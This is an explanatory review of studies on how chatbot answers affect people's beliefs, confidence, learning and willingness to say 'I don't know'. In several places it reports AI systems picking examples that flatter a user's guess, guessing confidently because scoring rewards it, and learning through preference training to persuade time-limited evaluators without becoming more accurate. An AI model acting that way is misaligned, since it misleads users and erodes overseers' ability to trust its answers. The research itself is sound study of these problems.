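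One might put all this down to vanity, but Batista and Griffiths show that a perfectly rational person could be misled in the same way. Suppose someone has seen some initial evidence d₀ and settled on a hypothesis h\*. They tell the chatbot about it and receive a new piece of evidence, d₁. By Bayes' rule, their confidence in any hypothesis h should then be:

p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

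If d₁ comes from the world, repeating this process will lead the person towards the truth. A sycophantic chatbot instead picks examples that fit h\*. The person doesn't know this and treats each example as independent support, so their confidence in h\* keeps growing, even though the chatbot would have given supporting examples for any guess.

Suppose a rule generates sets of three numbers between 1 and 100, and a user thinks it equally likely that the rule is "any even numbers" or "consecutive even numbers in rising order". The first rule allows 125,000 sets and the second only 48. If the chatbot offers 8-10-12 and the user takes it for a random example, the narrower rule becomes about 2,600 times as likely as the broader one, which makes the user more than 99.9% sure of it. This reasoning is correct for a random example, but the chatbot chose 8-10-12 because it fitted the user's guess.

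Batista and Griffiths also worked out what happens on average across many such users, assuming that each picks a guess in proportion to how probable it seems:

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

Users become surer of their initial guess, whether it is right or wrong. On average, the group gives the true hypothesis no more credence than before anyone asked the chatbot.

The researchers tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them, and rated their confidence. An AI agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then gave them another set of numbers, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The true rule was that all three numbers were even, but most people start with a narrower guess, such as numbers that go up by two.

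| How the AI gave examples | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Random sets of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Sets chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% |
| No instruction about examples, but told to praise the user | 11.8% |
| Sets chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1 | 5.9% |

People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as people who used the ordinary chatbot. Batista and Griffiths report that the ordinary chatbot inflated confidence about as much as one explicitly told to be sycophantic. The confidence results warrant some caution because 16% of the people who saw random examples gave no final rating, compared with 2% of those who saw examples fitting their guess.

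The choice of examples seems to have mattered more than praise, since the chatbot that praised its users did no worse than the ordinary one. The difference between examples chosen to fit and examples chosen to contradict was small enough to be chance, so the evidence is strongest for random examples. A person who asks why screens are giving them headaches may get a list of plausible mechanisms, but the list is little reason to blame the screens if the chatbot would have produced an equally good one for coffee.

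### How training produces these answers

Chatbots guess confidently partly because of how developers score answers. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that most tests only mark answers right or wrong, an argument Kalai and colleagues made in 2025. Suppose a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. A model whose best guess has probability p of being right earns p points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so it should always guess, however small p is.

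A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs k points, guessing earns on average:

p − k × (1 − p)

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points, and not answering scores zero. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, the expected score for answering is above zero only when p is greater than k ÷ (1 + k). With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

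Hu and colleagues note that the same kind of scoring is used in training. Developers often reward a model whenever an automatic check finds its final answer correct, and this can make its confidence less accurate. Teaching a model to say "I don't know" may also make it decline questions it could answer correctly. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* compares models answering short factual questions without web search and reports that most leading ones rarely decline. The same paper cites several studies in which longer reasoning made models less likely to abstain. Michael and colleagues found that reasoning models are nonetheless better calibrated when asked for a probability, so a model may be able to report its uncertainty when asked but still leave it out of its ordinary answers.

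Scoring of this kind explains why models guess, but not why their answers are so agreeable. The likelier cause of that is training on human preferences, in which raters compare answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind raters prefer. Raters can reward only what they notice, so they can prefer a convincing wrong answer to a correct one. Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that this training could make a model better at persuading evaluators with limited time that its answers were right, without making the answers more accurate. Batista and Griffiths attribute sycophancy partly to the same training. If raters prefer flattering responses, as Rathje's participants did, training on their ratings will make the model more flattering.

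### Whether fluency was a fair cue

One reply to all this is that readers are using a rule that has served them well. Good prose used to come mostly from people who knew their subject, so it made sense to give it some credit. Reber and Unkelbach defend a version of this view, based mainly on repeated statements. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a fluent statement is true:

p(true | fluent) = p(fluent | true) × p(true) ÷ [p(fluent | true) × p(true) + p(fluent | false) × p(false)]

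To simplify the calculation, they assume that true and false statements are equally likely to become fluent. The right-hand side reduces to p(true), the share of true statements among those a person encounters. They argue that if this share is above one half, a person is justified in treating fluency as a sign of truth.

Fluency is evidence of truth only if it is more common among true statements than among false ones. If statements that were hard to process were true just as often, a person could do as well by believing everything. Reber and Unkelbach give some reasons to think that true statements are more often fluent. The Great Pyramid has one true height and any number of false ones, so people should come across the true figure more often than any particular false one. True statements also tend to fit together, which makes them easier to process.

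Clear writing can similarly be a very useful clue that the writer understands the subject. Suppose half the people who write about a drug interaction understand it, and 80% of those who understand it write a clear, technical paragraph, compared with 10% of those who don't. A reader can then be 89% confident that the writer of a clear paragraph understands the interaction, but only 18% confident if the paragraph is unclear.

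Clear writing stops being a clue to accuracy when a chatbot writes every answer equally clearly, even if the chatbot is right more often than human writers were. A reader has good reason to believe the chatbot because it is usually right, but not to feel surer of a particular answer because it reads well.

People can learn to stop treating fluency as a sign of truth. In a 2007 experiment by Unkelbach, participants went through training in which the easy-to-read statements were false and the hard-to-read ones were true. Afterwards, they were more likely to judge an unfamiliar statement true if it was hard to read. But they could learn this only because they already knew whether the training statements were true, as with "A day has 24 h." Chatbot users often don't find out which answers were wrong, so they get few chances to learn that a well-written answer is no more likely to be right.

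## How reading an answer comes to feel like understanding

A person can believe an answer without understanding the subject, just as someone can accept a theorem because a computer has checked the proof. The man with the sore back may correctly believe that ibuprofen is risky with his blood-pressure drug but be unable to explain why. If a clear paragraph leaves him feeling that he can explain it, he is judging his own understanding, and he can be wrong even if every sentence in the paragraph is true.

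Ease of reading probably contributes to the feeling of understanding. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) cites a 2005 study in which Koriat and Bjork found that people were overconfident about material that felt fluent. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, note that learners also tend to overestimate their understanding when they practise with help they won't have in the test. A written explanation supplies every step, so a reader can't easily tell which steps they could have worked out themselves.

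### The illusion of explanatory depth

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 study in which Rozenblit and Keil tested how well people understand everyday mechanisms. Participants learned a seven-point scale with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. Next, they wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, showing how each step caused the next. Finally, they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

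Rozenblit and Keil found that participants rated their understanding of how mechanisms work lower after trying to explain them. They called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence can't fully account for it.

People notice at once if they can't name a country's capital, but they may mistake knowing what a zipper does and how to use it for knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people replace a hard question about the mechanism with an easier one about use. The wording of the question makes this easy, since someone who asks "How does this work?" about a Bluetooth speaker usually wants to know which button to press.

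The second rating is still a self-assessment, and a frustrating writing task might make some people underrate themselves. Testing what people can do with their knowledge gives stronger evidence. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites a study in which Chromik and colleagues showed people explanations of how an AI system made its decisions. The readers felt they understood the system but did poorly when asked to predict its decisions in new cases.

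Feeling that they understand a system may also make people trust it more. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), participants looked at charts meant to show how an AI system reached its decisions. Adding explanations written by a language model raised average perceived understanding from 3.61 to 3.96. Trust rose too, and a statistical analysis linked the two increases. The ratings don't measure whether participants actually understood the system better or whether it deserved the extra trust.

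### Searching the internet and feeling knowledgeable

Fisher, Goddu and Keil extended this work to search engines in 2015. They asked some participants to look up explanations online for questions such as how a zipper works, while others answered without searching. Everyone then rated how well they could explain, without outside help, the answers to unrelated questions. The people who had searched gave themselves higher ratings, although their searches had taught them nothing about the new questions.

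The effect persisted when the other group read the same explanations without searching for them, and even when searches returned nothing useful. Fisher and colleagues concluded that people with access to the internet partly mistake what they can look up for what they know. Eliseev and Marsh reproduced the main result in 2023, finding that people who searched for explanations rated their own ability higher than people who only read them.

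It is less clear whether chatbots have the same effect. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that illusions of understanding will grow as information becomes easier to get, and it treats asking an AI much like using a search engine. But if people feel knowledgeable partly because they found the explanation themselves, a chatbot that does the finding for them might inflate their self-ratings less.

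### Learning from a chatbot or from the web

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. In most of the experiments, people used either a chatbot or a web search to learn about a topic for as long as they liked, then wrote advice for a friend. Melumad and Yun expected the chatbot users to learn less deeply because a ready-made summary spares them the work of finding and combining sources.

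The chatbot users put less effort into their advice, which was shorter, less factual and more generic. Another 1,501 people, who didn't know how the writers had learned about the topic, rated the chatbot users' advice less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy. The difference remained when both groups of writers had seen the same core facts.

The advice is an indirect measure of knowledge, since someone can know a subject well and still put little effort into writing about it. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* reports that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, and that the results held in later experiments on topics that mattered to participants personally.

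*Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025) reported that ChatGPT users also felt they had learned less than Google users did. If they had learned less, that feeling was accurate in that respect. They may still have overestimated what they knew, but the comparison provides no evidence that chatbots create a larger illusion of understanding than web search does.

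An earlier study by Stadler and colleagues (2024) suggested something similar. They asked 91 university students to research the safety of nanoparticles in sunscreen using ChatGPT or a search engine. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* reports that the ChatGPT users felt they had made less mental effort, while the search users engaged with the research in more depth. ChatGPT has changed considerably since then, but people who read a summary, even a better one, still don't have to do the work of summarizing the material themselves.

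### Better scores and the same overestimate

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, studied how well people judge work they have done with a chatbot. They gave 246 Americans 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test and required them to prompt OpenAI's GPT-4o at least once per problem. Participants solved 13.0 problems on average but thought they had solved 16.5. An earlier sample of 3,543 people who had no AI solved 9.5 on average.

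The press coverage of such a result tends to be that AI makes people overestimate themselves, and Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* has that title. But the second experiment, with 452 people, included a group without AI and promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment:

| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
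| Problems participants thought they had solved | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| AUC of confidence in each answer | 0.62 | 0.61 |

In this experiment, the chatbot improved people's scores. But both groups overestimated their scores by almost the same amount, and they were about equally poor at telling which of their answers were right.

Using the chatbot changed who overestimated. The Dunning–Kruger effect is the tendency of low scorers to overestimate themselves more than high scorers do. That difference was smaller with the chatbot, and Fernandes and colleagues found signs in their statistical model that the effect had disappeared. The chatbot also brought people's scores closer together. In the first experiment, participants who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated themselves slightly more.

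These results don't show that people mistook the chatbot's ability for their own, because they were estimating how many problems they had solved "using the AI". Participants in the first experiment thought they would have solved only 11.6 on average without it. Their guesses for ChatGPT alone averaged 17.7, though a few impossible guesses above 20 raised that figure, and ChatGPT's actual average was 13.65. Much of their error may have come from overrating the chatbot. A current model would probably solve more of these problems, which could make a guess of 17 accurate even if users understood the logic no better.

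### Whether output, understanding and self-assessment come apart

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) uses the Fernandes experiments to argue against the popular idea that AI simply makes the Dunning–Kruger effect worse. It proposes that AI use separates the quality of people's work from their competence. Before chatbots, a novice's essay usually read like one, so novices could judge their competence partly by the quality of their writing. A novice with a chatbot can produce an essay that looks like an expert's. If they judge themselves by that essay, their opinion of themselves will improve more than their understanding does.

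Koch calls this "AI-mediated metacognitive decoupling" and defines it by three conditions:

- Output improves much more than understanding.
- Self-assessment rises about as much as output.
- Calibration gets worse or fails to improve.

Koch doesn't expect this to happen to everyone. People with expertise in the subject, outside feedback or a habit of reflection have other ways to judge themselves.

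The Fernandes data fit the second condition almost exactly, but so would data from people with perfect self-knowledge. In the second experiment, the chatbot group scored 3.6 points higher than the other group, and their estimates of their scores were 3.5 points higher. Participants were estimating their scores with the chatbot, so accurate estimates would have risen by about the same amount. The third condition is easy to meet because unchanged calibration satisfies it. The experiment can't test the first condition because it didn't measure understanding.

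A field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students supports Koch better. Students who practised with an unrestricted chatbot based on GPT-4 did 48% better during practice than students without one, but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. As Maier and colleagues note, they didn't recognise that their performance had suffered. (Losing a skill one already has, after long use of AI, is a separate problem.)

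Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found almost the reverse. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Half could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool, and the rest could use only ordinary sources such as Google and Wikipedia. Everyone then took a test without help.

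Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. They wrote better essays and learned more but felt no more knowledgeable than the others, which contradicts Koch's second condition. In both groups, students' ratings of their own knowledge rose from about 1.5 to nearly 5 on a ten-point scale.

The size of the learning gain is less certain. More students in the AI group broke the test rules, and excluding those who admitted it cuts the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. A week later, when nobody broke the rules, the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

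Students also underestimated their scores in the second session. They thought they had answered about 37% of the questions correctly, but the true average was 51%. Those who had been allowed AI estimated that it had raised their scores by 3.0 points, close to the measured 3.9, while those who hadn't been allowed it imagined a gain of 25.5 points. Maier and colleagues also found that people underestimated their scores on a test of fractions, whether or not they had practised with AI. Using a chatbot evidently doesn't automatically make people overestimate themselves.

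How students used the chatbot seems to have mattered. Most used it mainly for explanations, and their advantage on the test persisted. About 9% of users had it do the work for them. Their first essays were rated 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI, but the advantage had vanished a week later when they wrote alone. This fits the pattern Koch describes, but only a handful of students were involved, and they had chosen for themselves how to use the chatbot.

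Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) compared felt and tested understanding more directly in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*. They randomly assigned 85 people, mostly students, to one of four chatbots. In one task, participants had six to eight minutes to learn an academic concept. They then rated their understanding of it and answered an open question, which a researcher marked out of 3.

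Users of an ordinary chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5 but averaged 1.90 on the question. Another version asked users to put each explanation into their own words and then corrected their versions. These users rated their understanding slightly lower, at 4.32, but scored higher, at 2.36. Having to explain the material may have shown them what they had missed, much as writing about zippers did for Rozenblit and Keil's participants.

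These differences are imprecise because only about 21 people used each version. The rating out of 5 and the mark out of 3 measure different things, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the size of the illusion. Every participant used a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether a textbook would have left readers just as overconfident. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* describes the same problem with online videos and says people usually overestimate how much they have learned.

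Together, the experiments support a narrower claim than Koch's. People can produce better work with a chatbot without understanding the subject better, particularly if the chatbot does the work for them. They often misjudge how much they know, but there is little evidence that they usually do so more than people learning by other means.

### Tutoring and tested learning

Chatbots can also improve understanding. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other studies of AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations on tests (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* reports a larger average gain of 0.53 across 12 trials of personalised learning aids based on language models. The results of those trials varied so much that the paper rates the evidence as very low certainty, and a new trial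 could plausibly find anything from serious harm to a very large benefit.

Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, tested which kind of help works. They recruited 400 adults who couldn't write an equation for the fencing around a rectangular field with a river on one side. Each person practised on three similar problems and received one of four kinds of feedback:

- the correct equation alone
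- the equation with a standard explanation
- the same explanation, with a chatbot adding an account of the person's particular mistake
- a conversation with a chatbot that withheld the answer and asked guiding questions

The conversation helped most. People corrected 64% of their mistakes through it, and on test questions similar to the practice problems they scored 0.24 standard deviations above the two groups that read explanations. Asher and colleagues had predicted that the conversation wouldn't improve learning, so their hopes are unlikely to explain the result. The conversation took nearly twice as long as the other kinds of feedback, but participants found it more interesting and less frustrating.

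Explanations tailored to a person's mistake helped no more than standard ones, and neither kind reliably helped more than seeing the correct equation. So a clear and accurate explanation may add little to what readers can do, even when it is written for them.

People who had the conversation also believed they had learned more than those who read explanations, by 0.52 standard deviations. Their performance was better too, but by a smaller margin. The published figures imply that reading explanations raised people's sense of having learned by only about 0.16 standard deviations compared with seeing the equation, which is too small to distinguish from no effect with groups of this size. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that reading an explanation alone creates a strong illusion of learning.

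Tutoring chatbots have had weaker results in schools, partly because students don't use them as intended. Bastani and colleagues also tested a version that gave teacher-designed hints. Its users avoided the damage to exam results but did no better than students who practised with a textbook and notes. Asher and colleagues also describe Oreopoulos and Low's two-year trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutoring chatbot, in 18 middle schools. Students used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes, and test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year. Human tutoring averages about 0.32. In the experiment with equations, the chatbot stepped in after every attempt, so students didn't have to ask for help.

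### Three illusions in research

Scientists also use AI to learn about things they can't easily check for themselves. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued that this exposes them to three illusions. The first is the illusion of explanatory depth. A researcher whose model accurately predicts how a protein folds or how people will vote may wrongly think they understand why.

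They called the second the illusion of exploratory breadth. Researchers may believe they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those their AI tools can test. For example, a psychologist who uses a language model in place of human participants can study answers to questionnaires, but not how people behave in a room together. If many researchers use the same tools, whole subjects may receive less attention without anyone deciding to neglect them.

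The third is the illusion of objectivity. Researchers may think an AI tool has no point of view, or represents every one, although its answers depend on its training data and its developers' choices. Someone who asks a model to judge grant applications might consider it fairer than a human panel simply because it has no career or rivals.

Messeri and Crockett made a conceptual argument and did not measure how many scientists have these illusions. The first illusion has the most experimental support, though most of that support comes from ordinary people rating everyday objects. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, questions whether scientists generally have such illusions. Every scientific explanation leaves out some causes, and a scientist who treats an explanation as provisional and tries to refute it does not believe it is complete.

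Heck recommends formal models and preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. A formal model makes a scientist write out each step of an explanation, which can expose gaps, as Rozenblit and Keil's writing task did. Preregistration makes it harder to reinterpret a failed prediction. Neither would do much about exploratory breadth, because a researcher can test a hypothesis rigorously without noticing which other hypotheses the tools have left out.

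## Adopting wrong answers and ceasing to say "I don't know"

Someone who overestimates how well they understand a correct answer still holds a true belief. If the answer is wrong, they will hold a false belief unless they notice the error or decline to answer. Chatbots now make few mistakes on questions that are easy to score, so two research teams in 2026 introduced mistakes deliberately. One measured how often people adopted the wrong answers, and the other measured how often people still admitted that they didn't know.

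### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes easily to mind. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.

Study 1 had 359 people try the puzzles in a university laboratory. About a third worked alone. The rest had a chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, next to each puzzle and could consult, ignore or overrule it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way.

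People who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. These averages include the nearly half of puzzles on which they never consulted it. When they consulted it, they followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself.

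The 79.8% follow rate overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because its wrong answer was always the tempting one, which many participants would have given anyway. Suppose that people who consulted it would otherwise have done as well as those who worked alone, and that it made no difference when they didn't consult it. For every 100 wrong answers they looked at, they adopted about 80, but they would have got 54 of those puzzles wrong without help. The drop in accuracy works out at about 27 right answers lost per 100 consultations, which is a large effect but only about a third of the follow rate.

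Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers, from 65.3% to 77.0%. Some increase was reasonable, since even a chatbot wrong half the time raised average accuracy to about 51%. But confidence rose by 11.7 points and accuracy by only 5 or 6. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not reliably less confident.

People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. Across all of Shaw and Nave's studies, the accuracy of the more trusting participants depended more on whether the chatbot was right, so their trust probably also helped them when its answers were correct.

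### Time pressure, pay and feedback

In Study 2, 485 people could use the chatbot on every puzzle except one, which Shaw and Nave placed at random to measure unaided performance. About half the participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit cut unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%, but it didn't make people follow wrong advice more often (72.3% of the time with the limit, 74.6% without).

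Under time pressure, people who used the chatbot at least twice got 71.3% of the puzzles right when its answers were correct and 12.1% when they were wrong. Even without time pressure, people working alone scored far below 71.3%. Shaw and Nave counted unfinished puzzles as wrong, so slow typing may account for some of the errors.

Study 3 tested whether payment and feedback would help people judge advice better. Of 450 online participants, about half earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and found out immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), which suggests they had become better at telling good advice from bad rather than just more suspicious.

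| Puzzles answered correctly | Without chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Pay and feedback improved unaided work even more, so people had more right answers to lose. A wrong chatbot cost them 18.7 points compared with working alone, while it cost the other group 11.7. Across all puzzles with the chatbot, people with pay and feedback got 63.3% right, about the same as they managed without it. The others went from 42.4% to 49.6%. A chatbot that was right half the time therefore helped only the people who were doing worse by themselves. (The unaided figures in Study 3 come from one puzzle per person, so they are less precise than the rest.)

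Participants in Study 3 rated their confidence after each answer, before any feedback. They were about as confident when the chatbot had been wrong as when it had been right. Still, the answers they were surer of were more often correct.

### Giving an answer instead of "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, that measured suspension of judgment, which is declining to answer because one doesn't know enough. Shaw and Nave didn't measure this. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could always decline to answer.

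The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would tend to make up an answer. Their chatbot, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all the questions about these details wrong. In Study 1a, participants could ask the live model each question, but it failed to reply to about 10% of requests. In the later experiments, the researchers showed participants replies the model had given in Study 1a.

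| | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Study 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Study 2, no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
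| Study 4, stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In every experiment, people with access to the chatbot almost never declined to answer. In Studies 2 to 4, they attempted more questions than people without it but got fewer right. Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, the chatbot must have led some of them away from correct answers they would otherwise have given.

People seem to have copied the chatbot most of the time. Of its 18 prepared replies, one is correct by the researchers' marking scheme (the turtle in *Momo* is green) and another arguably is (the team wears white with dark blue trim). Someone who copied every reply would have got between 6% and 11% right, and participants who had the chatbot and nothing at stake got between 7% and 11%.

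In Study 2, participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without stakes, people who didn't have the chatbot reported an average confidence of 29.6, close to the 28% of answers they got right. Those who had it reported an average of 75.9 but got 10% right.

Part of the fall in "I don't know" answers may have little to do with judgment. The researchers counted blank responses and random typing, along with explicit admissions of ignorance, as suspensions of judgment. A bored participant who would otherwise have left the box empty could copy the chatbot's reply with little more effort. The table doesn't show how many suspensions were blanks.

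### What stakes changed, and a prediction that failed

In the conditions with stakes, people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. By the earlier calculation about penalties for errors, they should have answered only when they were more than 50% sure.

Marcoccia and colleagues expected stakes to make people decline to answer more often, and expected the chatbot to weaken this effect. The second prediction, their preregistered main hypothesis, failed in all three experiments that tested it. In Study 2, stakes had no reliable effect on how often people declined, with or without the chatbot. In Study 3, which reminded people of the payments at every question, stakes raised the rate of declining by 9 points without the chatbot and by 6 points with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

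Suspension rose by a similar number of percentage points in both groups. Proportionally, it more than quadrupled among people with the chatbot, from 1.7% to 7.8%, and rose by less than a third among people without it. By that proportional measure, stakes had a greater effect when AI was available, which is the opposite of the prediction. The two measures give different results because suspension was so close to zero with the chatbot.

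Stakes also made people rely less on the chatbot. In Study 3, they consulted it on an average of 4.5 of the six questions with stakes and 5.3 without, and got 16% right instead of 11%. But the averages for the stakes conditions in Study 2 imply that a person still lost about 38 cents over six questions with the chatbot, and about 7 cents without it.

Study 4 automatically displayed the chatbot's reply next to every question, much as a search engine puts an AI summary above its results. Without stakes, suspension of judgment fell from 35% to 1%, about as much as when people had to ask for advice. The similarity is not very surprising, because people in Study 3 had asked for advice on almost 90% of the questions. But the result does show that an AI's answer can affect people who didn't ask for it.

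### When access to a chatbot helps on average

Shaw and Nave accept that relying on a more accurate system can be sensible, so these results don't show that the participants were irrational. In an article by Wharton Executive Education (2026), Nave says the goal is to help people benefit from right answers without being harmed by wrong ones. Shaw and Nave's figures can be used to calculate how accurate a chatbot must be for access to it to do more good than harm.

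Let q be the share of puzzles the chatbot gets right. In Study 1, people with access were right 71.0% of the time when it was right and 31.5% of the time when it was wrong, so their expected accuracy is:

0.710 × q + 0.315 × (1 − q)

Access helps if this is higher than the 0.458 that people achieved alone:

0.315 + 0.395 × q > 0.458

q > 0.143 ÷ 0.395 ≈ 0.36

A chatbot that is right on more than about 36% of the puzzles therefore raises average accuracy. If it were right on 95% of them, people who behaved as they did in Study 1 would get 69% right. Underreliance would then be much the bigger problem. Over 100 puzzles, people would lose about 28 right answers by failing to consult or follow the chatbot when it was right, and less than one because of its mistakes.

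The result depends on several assumptions, including that people consult and follow the chatbot equally often however accurate it is. They would probably use a more accurate one more often, which would increase the benefit from its right answers but also make its rare mistakes more persuasive.

It also matters which questions the chatbot gets wrong. Shaw and Nave chose them at random. A real chatbot's mistakes do little extra harm if most of them are on questions people would get wrong anyway, but if most are on questions people could have answered alone, the chatbot has to be right more often to be worth using.

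The calculation also treats every mistake as equally costly. Suppose the chatbot's errors fell on questions where a mistake was ten times as serious as on the others. Access would then help only if:

0.252 × q > 10 × 0.143 × (1 − q)

Here 0.252 is the gain in accuracy when the chatbot is right, and 0.143 is the loss when it is wrong. The chatbot would now have to be right about 85% of the time.

People who get more questions right on their own need a more accurate chatbot to benefit from using it. The same calculation for Study 3 gives a break-even chatbot accuracy of 31% for people without pay or feedback and 53% for people with them. An expert who gets 95% of questions right alone might need a chatbot that is almost always right.

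Even when access helps on average, people may be bad at choosing which answers to accept. In Study 1, participants followed right advice only 13 percentage points more often than wrong advice. They could have kept most of the benefit and avoided some of the loss by checking a few answers, but whether that was worth the effort depends on how much they cared about the puzzles.

### Whether the participants had reason to believe the chatbot

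Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately used wrong advice, so that following it couldn't count as sensible reliance on an accurate tool. But the participants didn't know the researchers had picked questions the model couldn't answer. They could judge the advice only by their experience of chatbots, which mostly answer factual questions correctly. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash the same six questions, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others.

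This weakens the conclusion that AI lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to answer. Suppose someone answers only when they are more than 50% sure. They decline a question about a film because they are only 30% sure. After seeing the chatbot's reply, they are 75% sure, so they answer. Their threshold is still 50%, but they have trusted a bad source. The confidence ratings in Study 2 fit this explanation well, and Marcoccia and colleagues list trust in the AI among the possible mechanisms.

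In the conditions without stakes, a wrong answer cost nothing, so people had no financial reason to decline to answer. In the other conditions, the stakes were small, at most 60 cents in total, though that was more than the base payment of 30 pence. Someone deciding whether to take a medicine has much more reason to stop and check.

The tasks were artificial in other ways too. People rarely need to know the colour of an animated turtle, and leading chatbots now solve puzzles like the bat and ball easily, so Shaw and Nave had to instruct their chatbot to get them wrong. The experiments show that people often accept a plausible wrong answer, but not how often real chatbots give such answers or how often people would notice.

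### Whether people learn that a chatbot is unreliable

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested in four preregistered experiments whether people learn from experience that a chatbot is often wrong and stop following it. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In most conditions the adviser was a language model, which the researchers told to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could.

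In the first four discussions, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, the question was one the participant was unsure about, and the model always disagreed with their original answer. Participants learned the correct answer after each discussion in the first experiment but got no feedback in the second.

| Participants who adopted the model's answer in the fifth discussion | Previously always right | Previously right half the time | Previously always wrong |
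|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Without feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |

Without feedback, people were as willing to believe a model that had been wrong four times in a row as one that had been right every time. Jones and colleagues had expected them to notice indirect signs of unreliability. The feedback results suggest that people started with high trust and lost it when they saw errors, rather than building it up from a low level.

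A third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or no feedback. This time, the last question was one they had answered correctly and were, on average, 95% sure about, and the model's response supported the wrong answer. Without feedback, 38% of students gave up their correct answer if the model had been right earlier, and 48% did if it had been wrong, a difference that could be due to chance.

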